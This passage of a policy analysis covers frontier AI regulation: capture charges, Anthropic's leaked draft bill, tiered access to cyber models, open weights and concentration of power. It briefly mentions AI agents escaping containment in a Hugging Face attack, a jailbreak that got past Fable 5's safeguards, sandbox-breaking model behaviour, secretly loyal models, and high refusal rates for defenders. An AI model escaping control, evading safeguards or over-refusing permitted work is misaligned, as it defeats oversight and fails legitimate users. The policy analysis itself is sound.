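The counts show how often a channel came up, not how much it changed any law. Showing the experts a list may have prompted some of the answers, and people from the companies might have described the same meetings as ordinary technical advice. The interviews also took place before any state had passed a law on frontier AI, so the experts were mostly predicting.

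### What companies tell federal agencies

Capture theory predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. In November 2026, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this prediction in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, kept the 2,664 that seemed substantive, and used a language model to extract the evidence each cited.

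Businesses cited less than most other groups. Among comments of the same length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but other groups cited their own material about as often.

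Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign of capture through information. They add that businesses can reach policymakers in other ways, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to the groups that represent them.

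The study measures what commenters submitted, not whether agencies changed anything in response. A short list of citations is also consistent with the information management that Wei and colleagues describe, since a company can benefit from knowing more than the regulator without putting what it knows in writing. The study also does not cover state legislatures, which have produced most of the important rules on frontier AI so far.

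### The charge that companies want strict rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Soon afterward, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a draft of Trump's order on state AI laws blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as those in California and Colorado. Colorado's inclusion is odd, because its law dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

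Suppose a rule costs the market leader $50 million a year but prevents new rivals from taking $200 million of its annual profit. The leader is $150 million a year better off with the rule, so it has a financial reason to support it.

Large AI companies can use regulation to burden their rivals only if the rules apply to those rivals. The revenue threshold in the state laws mostly exempts start-ups, for which the fixed costs of compliance would matter most. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's closest competitors, have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for rules that could stop developers from publishing open-weight models, since free models take business from companies that sell access to theirs. It would also be more plausible if lawmakers required a licence to train a frontier model.

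### The charge that companies want weak rules

Other critics think that companies talk about safety to avoid strict regulation. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a company might develop a safety test, set the passing score, and persuade officials to adopt both as the standard.

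A company can even gain from supporting a binding law. Suppose a strict law would cost it $500 million a year and has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $200 million. A weak law would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of the strict one to 5%. The expected cost would then be $45 million ($20 million plus 5% of $500 million), so supporting the weak law saves the company an expected $155 million a year. Preemption makes this strategy more effective because it also removes the chance that a state will pass the strict law.

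The two charges predict different behaviour, and both differ from what a company would do if it mainly wanted safety.

| What to look at | Company wants a barrier | Company wants weak rules | Company wants safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rivals | Costly duties reach them | It hardly matters | Duties reach them if their models are dangerous |
| Government powers | Officials can keep newcomers out | Officials can rarely use them | Officials can use them in time |
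| Stricter state laws | Acceptable if rivals suffer more | Congress should remove them | Congress should keep or match them |
| After a serious incident | Asks for more obstacles to entry | Keeps its old proposal | Asks for stronger rules, including for itself |

Private proposals are more informative than public essays, because the people who write them don't expect praise for them. Outsiders rarely see one.

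### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published AEGIS, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular outside evaluation. Critics compared the bill with the FRONTIER Act.

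| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence to assess the largest developers | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Later changes to the standards | Commerce can write rules | Almost no power to write rules |
| State laws that would fall | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same, plus state orders that suspend a model |

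The draft gives little support to the charge that Anthropic wants a barrier to entry. The company based the draft on a framework from June, which would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A well-funded new lab could exceed the spending threshold before it earned much, but an ordinary start-up would have no obligations.

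Under the bill, the government could block a model only to avert a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would escape regulation. This objection overstates the problem, since the developer would still have to test and report, and victims could still sue, but the government couldn't use this power to stop the model.

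Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law. The numbers match those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them to help define which risks a company must write about, while the draft uses them to limit what the government may stop. The draft's list of dangers also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's includes.

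Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge would probably consider that anyway, since the government must first prove an imminent catastrophe, but the draft explicitly mentions only the harm of stopping the model.

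Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy, wants officials to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. Cimino had compared the draft's procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that even in workplace cases, where the dangers are much smaller, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the other side. The delay under Anthropic's draft would depend partly on how quickly Commerce could assemble its evidence, and much of that evidence would come from the evaluator.

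CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let a lab pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This rule would prevent a lab from paying for a favorable report, but the evaluator could still hope to be rehired. Suppose a lab pays $5 million a year, and a critical report raises the chance that it hires somebody else next year from 10% to 50%. That report would cost the evaluator an expected $2 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

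The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. Calvin said the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it takes powers from the states and makes the remaining federal power very hard to use. This concern is practical, because eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

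In June, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in its own framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft fails this test because it is weaker than the framework and, in places, than state law. Mowshowitz quotes Bores and agrees in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, adding that Anthropic seemed to be using the last months of a Republican Congress to get preemption through. Mowshowitz had not yet read the bill when he wrote this first response and relied on people who had.

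### Cimino's reply and what the draft suggests

Cimino said that the draft was an early translation of the June framework and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would rewrite the preemption clause so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. It was also working on how to stop labs from seeking out lenient evaluators and how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry. He defended court review as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

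He also listed changes that Anthropic had made to the draft after the summer's incidents. A court could halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement. Developers would also have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything, because the developer would have had to report it, though the government might not have been able to block the model.

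Judged by the table above, the draft fits the charge about weak rules much better than the charge about barriers. Officials could seldom use its main power, it would override stricter state laws, and the proposal changed only modestly after serious incidents. But it contains parts that a company seeking only weak rules would probably have left out. Bullock thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information, and Hashim praised its provisions on company security.

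Fear of the government could also explain some of it. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA reports. Bullock noted that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. This explains the demanding court procedure and perhaps the lack of federal licensing, but not why states should lose their power to suspend a model. Cimino explained preemption by saying that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves both state and federal regulation unconstrained. That may be true, but it makes preemption a concession in exchange for strong federal rules, and the draft's rules were weaker than those of a bill that already had a Republican sponsor.

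The revised text will be better evidence than the argument about motives. The charge about weak rules will be much less convincing if Anthropic proposes licensed evaluators and leaves state shutdown powers alone, but more convincing if it changes only the wording that critics noticed.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

AI companies also backed two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on the auditor registry.

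The companies' support says little by itself, because a company that wants credible audits and a company that wants friendly auditors would both back such laws. The important decisions come later, when the state sets its criteria for verifiers. Companies will have more reason to lobby over those criteria than they had over the laws. Three details would show whose interests they serve:

- whether a verifier can earn most of its income from one developer
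- whether the developer can dismiss a verifier after a bad report
- whether the public can see what the verifier found

A registry lists auditors for buyers but does not determine which one is hired. Anthropic's leaked preemption clause might also have displaced California's standards for verifiers, because it covered state laws on outside evaluation. The company would then have supported a California system while proposing a federal bill that could override it. Cimino's promised revision would remove that conflict.

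### Two identical bills

Suppose the leading AI company endorses one of two bills with identical text and says nothing about the other. Both bills would impose the same duties if they became law, so someone who understood the text and its effects perfectly would have no reason to prefer either.

Nobody understands a bill that well, so the endorsement can still be informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a bill is bad for the public. How much the endorsement should change this depends on how often the company endorses bad bills compared with good ones. If it endorses a share *a* of bad bills and a share *b* of good ones, the new probability that the bill is bad is

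0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

| Bad bills the company endorses | Good bills the company endorses | Chance that an endorsed bill is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 15% |

In the first row, the endorsement is not evidence for or against the bill. In the last, it counts in the bill's favour, as it might if the company feared that one accident would ruin the whole industry. Sacks and the critics of the leaked draft both seem to have something like the third row in mind, though they disagree about what makes the bills bad. Nobody has measured these rates, and a single company has endorsed too few bills for anyone to estimate them well.

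The endorsement matters less once experts have read the bill. If they study the text and lower their estimate of the chance that it is bad from 30% to 5%, the endorsement raises that estimate only to about 7%, using the rates in the second row. An endorsement is most useful as a reason to read certain clauses carefully, especially those on thresholds, evaluators and preemption.

If a company's support for a bill is some evidence against it, the company's silence or hostility must be some evidence for it. With the rates in the second row, a bill that the company declines to endorse has a 22% chance of being bad. Few people who cite Anthropic's support as evidence against SB 53 would accept Andreessen's hostility to AI regulation as evidence for the bill, but they would need a reason to treat the two differently.

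### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommend different remedies for different channels. Governments can hire and train their own technical experts so that they depend less on what companies tell them. Academics could study frontier models without a company's help if they had funding from outside the industry and access to computing power and data. Stronger conflict-of-interest rules and better public salaries would make officials less tempted to please a future employer. Civil society groups could join the process before companies have settled which questions it will address.

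The most direct remedy for outside evaluators is to prevent developers from choosing the evaluators they pay for. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a state agency could assign the evaluators, as some Californians have proposed. The evaluator in the example above would then lose nothing by writing a critical report. The agency would become a more attractive target for lobbying, so assigning evaluators at random from a licensed pool would help.

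The power to update the rules is harder to get right. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing research institute, told Hashim that a law which preempts state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. But an agency that can strengthen a standard can usually weaken it too, and companies will still be lobbying it years after the public has lost interest. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a minimum in the statute that the agency can only add to. Floor preemption would also help, because a company that had captured the federal regulator would still be subject to any stricter state laws.

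Lawmakers could also require companies to publish any bill text they send to a legislator. Anthropic announced changes to its preemption clause within days of the leak, after lawyers and advocates had read the draft line by line. Without the leak, only a few congressional offices would have seen the draft.

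## The argument that restricting access concentrates private power

Restricting access could concentrate private power even if every safeguard against regulatory capture worked. An honest regulator might find that only three companies could keep a dangerous model safe from thieves and misuse, so it would license those three and refuse everyone else. Hospitals, banks and smaller AI companies would then have to rent the strongest AI from those three companies, on terms the companies set.

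This objection applies to rules about who may train, hold or use the strongest systems, such as licences and bans on open-weight models. It is a weak objection to requirements that companies report incidents or publish safety plans. Rules that don't restrict access can also favour big companies, as GDPR seems to have done in online advertising, but they still allow smaller companies to offer the same product.

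### Howard's argument

In 2023 a group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested that governments might license companies to release or even develop them. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). His argument goes roughly like this:

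1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never help someone do harm.
2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service, such as a filtered chatbot.
3. People with full access can do far more than users of the service. They can retrain the model for new tasks, study its internal workings and run it without filters.
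4. Better AI helps people build better AI, so those with full access also improve their systems faster.
5. Licensing confines full access to a few companies, and the gap between them and everyone else keeps growing.
6. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, these few could become "more powerful than any state".

Howard argues that licensing would be unnecessary and do modest damage if AI stops improving before it becomes very dangerous. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would give it to a handful of companies. He also expects models to leak despite the restrictions, because a model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy, and the people most willing to steal or bribe would be the first to get it.

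The fourth step in the argument is that the gap grows over time. Suppose companies with full access improve their systems by 30% a year and everyone else improves theirs by 20%. If they start level, the companies are about 8% ahead after one year and 49% ahead after five. The gap grows more slowly, or not at all, if outsiders can learn from what the companies sell, for example through distillation. So far the best open-weight models have stayed within months of the closed ones, and the lag shows no clear trend. That doesn't refute Howard's argument, because the United States has neither licensed frontier training nor banned open weights.

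Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. The Hugging Face attack is a serious problem for this claim, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. Howard could reply that running a test counts as use, but a law that covered only hospitals, banks and other customers would not have applied to OpenAI's tests.

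Howard also thought limits on computing power were unenforceable, partly because volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers to train large models. Three years later, the strongest open-weight models come from well-funded companies, most of them Chinese. A limit on training therefore looks easier to enforce within one country than he expected, but no easier abroad.

### Who gets the strongest models in 2026

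The leading American companies now restrict their most dangerous functions much as Howard described. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is widely available but blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes mainly to organisations Anthropic has vetted, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak is a similar system for cybersecurity.

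| Who | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra without its most advanced cyber functions |
| Approved defenders | Mythos 5.2 | General models with looser cyber safeguards (Daybreak Blue) |
| Approved specialists in offensive testing | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber (Daybreak Red) |
| The company itself | The trained parameters | The trained parameters |

Even the vetted customers don't have full access in Howard's sense. They send their requests to the company's servers, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company normally keeps Mythos data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Only the developer can retrain the model freely or run it without outside monitoring.

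OpenAI has published a rough measure of the difference between tiers. In August it gave its models advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of them, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for approved defenders on Daybreak Blue. Most of this gap reflects what the models are permitted to do rather than how capable they are. On a separate test of writing exploits, Sol with Blue access did better than the specialist model in the standard setting.

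The restrictions are also narrow. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. So the gap between vetted customers and the public is large in cybersecurity and biology, small in most other work, and not obviously growing. Outsiders can't measure the gap between the companies and everyone else because they don't know what the companies can do with unreleased models.

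Some defenders already complain about the access they get. Many have met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is close to what Howard predicted, since the restrictions bind only people who ask for permission.

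### Law or company choice

No safety law created these tiers. SB 53 doesn't limit who may use a model, and New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force when the companies introduced the tiers. Anthropic chose to offer Mythos 5, launched on 9 June, only to a small group of partners in its security programme, Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the limits on Astra by the company's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy.

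The government did play a part. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the June launch as a collaboration with it. On 12 June Washington used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationalities quickly enough. A small group of organisations apparently kept an older version, Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to a list of trusted companies but kept licensing restrictions for other companies, Hiru News reported. The government then decided which companies could use the model until it lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

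Tiered access in 2026 therefore comes mostly from company policy, with some official pressure and one short order. Companies will restrict access even without a licensing law, which weakens the claim that safety legislation causes the concentration. Repealing every state safety law would leave the tiers in place. A licensing law could still make the tiers harder to undo, because a company can drop its own policy in a day and a customer can currently switch to a rival with looser rules.

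Company control also has problems, because a developer deciding who gets its strongest cyber model is choosing among customers, some of whom may compete with it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company said that the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber functions included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, but it declined to name the organisations. Without a list, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI chose them for their defensive work or their budgets.

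### Resilience instead of restriction

Howard's main remedy was openness. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on preparing society for attacks. They call policies that limit who may hold powerful AI "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear weapons policy. They want governments to build resilience instead, which is society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whoever caused it.

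Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model may not have enough information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If a criminal uses AI to write a phishing email, a message that tricks an employee into giving away a password, the request may look exactly like ordinary marketing, so a model that refuses it will also refuse honest customers. They argue that email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they operate where the attack arrives, and they also work against emails written by humans. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor would fight bioterrorism mainly by controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for them.

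Critics of restricting access also think it makes society brittle. If thousands of organisations depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. If the parameters leak, a country that relied on keeping them secret has no second defence. And if only a few companies hold the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to find some of the dangers.

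*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that open-weight models are at most a few months behind, so restriction can't give defenders much time. It accepts that a short delay may help. How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose attackers can get an equally capable open model six months after a restricted one appears. A browser company that uses the restricted model to fix its flaws in two months is ready in time. A hospital that needs a year is exposed for six months, and a hospital without access to the restricted model may not have started.

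Mozilla's experience supports the view that AI can strengthen defence. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in the Firefox browser. But Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, unlike most small hospitals and water companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name hospitals, schools and power grids among the systems most at risk. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to spend money and work together. A legislator could reasonably support temporary restrictions because building resilience, the better policy, hasn't happened.

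The most important concession in "AI as Normal Technology" is that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper divides resilience policies into those that help whatever happens, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and those that help only if AI remains a fairly ordinary technology. It puts promoting open models in the second group, and recommends pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

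### What publishing the weights does

Once a developer has released an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, or weights, the developer can't cut off a user's access, install a better filter or take the model back. It can keep later models private, but the old one stays available for as long as someone keeps a copy.

The June episode shows what a developer gives up by letting people download a model. The government's order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut the model down, trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and brought the model back. None of this would have worked on copies people had already downloaded. A business that depends on a downloaded copy benefits from this, because neither the developer nor the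 government can suddenly cut off its access.

Publishing a model lets universities study it without the developer's permission and gives start-ups an alternative to the big suppliers. It doesn't make everyone equal, however, because few organisations can afford the data centres needed to run a large model for millions of customers.

### The marginal risk test

People who want to restrict a model often list the harmful things it can do. The marginal risk test asks how much harm becomes possible beyond what existing tools already allow:

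marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm with existing tools

Expected harm here should take into account any attacks that defenders prevent by using the same model.

The technique in the Amazon researchers' report got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing that weaker models didn't already offer, so its marginal risk was close to zero. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale, although the government did lift its controls soon afterwards.

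If Anthropic had published the weights, an attacker could remove the filters and use everything the underlying model can do. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time and all but the most skilled human experts, so an attacker could not do the same work with existing tools. The marginal risk would be much higher, although it would shrink as other open models caught up.

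An unnamed security firm later told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found. If Mythos found 600 bugs, existing frontier models would have found about 500 of them, and Mythos would have added about 100. For attackers, Mythos should be compared with the best tool they can get, which may be an open-weight model several months behind. Mythos would probably add more than 100 bugs to what that model could find. How much harm follows depends on whether attackers or defenders find those bugs first.

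A regulator who applies the test to one release at a time can miss a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly damage from cyberattacks by 5% over the previous model. No single release looks alarming, but after twenty releases the damage is about 2.7 times as high. The regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed earlier date.

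### Capital concentrates without a rule

Howard estimated in 2023 that training a leading model cost around $100 million, which he thought many large companies and most governments could afford. The sums are now much larger. American companies are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres in 2026, according to *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). A company that can't raise billions can't compete at the frontier, whether or not the law requires a licence. Howard himself described forces that would concentrate the industry even without regulation, including Google's data, its in-house chips and the tendency of products with more users to improve faster.

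This is a strong reply to the claim that safety rules are the main cause of concentration, but licensing can still make concentration worse. If high costs have already reduced the field to five companies, a licensing rule that removes two of them harms competition more than it would in a field of fifty.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, think the wealth and political power of AI companies are the greatest danger that AI poses to society. They argue that the companies want to capture the value that whole industries now create, from software to legal services, and that data centres are small by comparison. They give the example of Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people. Township officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement, and the project went ahead.

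Schneier and Sanders also point to a Democratic primary for Congress in New York, where political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the AI safety debate. They think both companies profit from the idea that their products are almost too powerful to control. That may be true, but it is an inference about motives, and the opposing spending suggests that the two companies probably also disagree about what the law should require.

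Schneier and Sanders propose more regulation by the states, a tax on AI computation, public financing of elections, and "public AI", systems that governments or other public bodies develop for public benefit. So people who fear private power can reach opposite conclusions about regulation. Howard fears that rules on development will entrench the biggest companies, while Schneier and Sanders fear that the same companies will do as they like without rules. A tax or a limit on political spending would also affect the companies' money, which open weights leave untouched.

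### Using AI to seize power

The most extreme worry is that a small group, perhaps a company's executives or politicians working with them, could use advanced AI to take over a country. People who attempt this have always needed help from many others, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak the plan and technicians can walk out. If AI systems could do enough of these people's work and always obeyed, the group would need far fewer willing helpers. Nobody has taken over a country this way, and today's models may be far from making it possible.

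Anyone who takes the possibility seriously has reason to want oversight of how companies use their own models. Outsiders could check who inside a company can run a model without safeguards, whether the company keeps records those people can't alter, and whether someone has trained the model to be secretly loyal to its owners. SB 53 requires large developers to report on risks from internal use, but its definition of catastrophic risk counts a model's crimes only if no human meaningfully oversees them. That definition would cover a seizure of power badly, because executives who deliberately used an obedient model for that purpose would be overseeing it closely.

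The same worry is a reason not to let one group alone hold the strongest systems, because other groups with similar systems could resist that group. Some other dangers, though, increase with the number of holders. If each holder had a 1% chance a year of attempting something terrible, for example, adding holders would make an attempt more likely. The 1% figure is invented, as are the other figures in the table.

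| | One holder | Ten holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone tries in a year | 1% | About 10% |
| Chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds | 50% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of a successful seizure | 0.5% | About 0.2% |
| Chance that an attempted biological attack succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Yearly chance of a successful biological attack | 0.5% | About 5% |

Having ten holders instead of one makes a seizure of power less likely, because each can help stop the others, but it makes a biological attack about ten times as likely, since in this example the other nine can do little to stop a virus. If better vaccines and screening cut the attack's chance of success from 50% to 5%, ten holders would pose no greater risk of a successful attack than one did without those defences. Such defences therefore make it safer to spread access, and someone who expects little progress on them has more reason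 to accept a few closely watched holders.

### Rules that limit concentration

A government that restricts access to dangerous AI functions can try to stop developers from granting that access as they please. It could require a developer to publish its criteria, offer the same terms to everyone who meets them, answer applications within a fixed time and let rejected applicants appeal. OpenAI is already backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The main difference with a legal duty is that the company couldn't cancel it or quietly exclude a competitor's customers.

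Antitrust authorities can address other parts of the problem by blocking a merger between two frontier developers, or by stopping a company from using its control of chips or cloud computing to shut out rivals. But they usually need to show harm to competition, and a company could become politically dangerous while its prices were still falling. Outside auditors could check how a company uses its models internally, which a competition case might never examine.

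Requiring access also creates a safety risk, because every additional customer is another possible source of leaks or misuse. The rule therefore has to set a minimum security standard for applicants. If that standard is too high, only large firms will meet it, and the small hospitals that most need help will still have to wait.

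## The argument that governments will abuse the power to monitor and stop AI systems

Somebody has to enforce rules about who may build or use the strongest models, and in most proposals that person is a government official. Civil libertarians and many conservatives fear the official more than the companies. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An official can prevent an AI catastrophe only by acting early, often on secret evidence and before a model has hurt anyone.
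2. An official who can do that can also stop a model, or threaten to, because its developer is a political opponent.
3. Laws outlast the people who pass them, so the next government inherits the power.
4. Sooner or later some government will misuse it, and the damage may exceed the harm it prevents.

David Sacks's statements show how views of this power can depend on who holds it. In June 2026, three months after leaving his post as White House AI czar, he defended the Trump administration for forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 7 November, four days after Democrats won Congress, he predicted a federal AI department that would hold up each model until the developer addressed officials' complaints about "disinformation". He expected the result to be "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship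 Plan Yet* (2026).

Some Democrats do want such an agency, but for safety. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for one that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown. If Congress created it in 2027, Trump's appointees would be the first to run it, since his term lasts until January 2029.

The same worry arises about other government powers. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch that broad powers over emergencies and national security "invite abuse", but disagrees with him about the remedy.

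"Abuse" covers three different problems, which need different remedies:

- Error: an honest official misjudges the danger and stops a harmless model. Better evidence and a quick appeal would help.
- Political misuse: an official stops a model to punish its developer, or spares one as a favour. Better evidence won't help if the official doesn't care what it shows, so the remedy has to be an independent judge.
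- Permanent surveillance: the government starts collecting data on who uses computing power, and never stops. Winning an appeal against one order doesn't change this, so the law has to limit what officials collect and for how long.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military exclude suppliers it considers dangerous from its contracts. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the designation as retaliation.

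In late March, federal judge Rita Lin blocked it. Tech Jack Solutions reports that her order also lifted wider federal restrictions on Claude, and that she called the government's conduct retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about the contract dispute.

This case is the best evidence that officials will misuse power over an AI company for political reasons, because a judge examined it and concluded that they had. That conclusion supported an injunction, which is not a final judgment. But the power came from procurement law, so rejecting every AI safety bill would have left it in place. The case also shows that a court can undo this kind of order within weeks.

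### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a licence before it gave either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

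Lutnick relied on two export-control rules, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its exports will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

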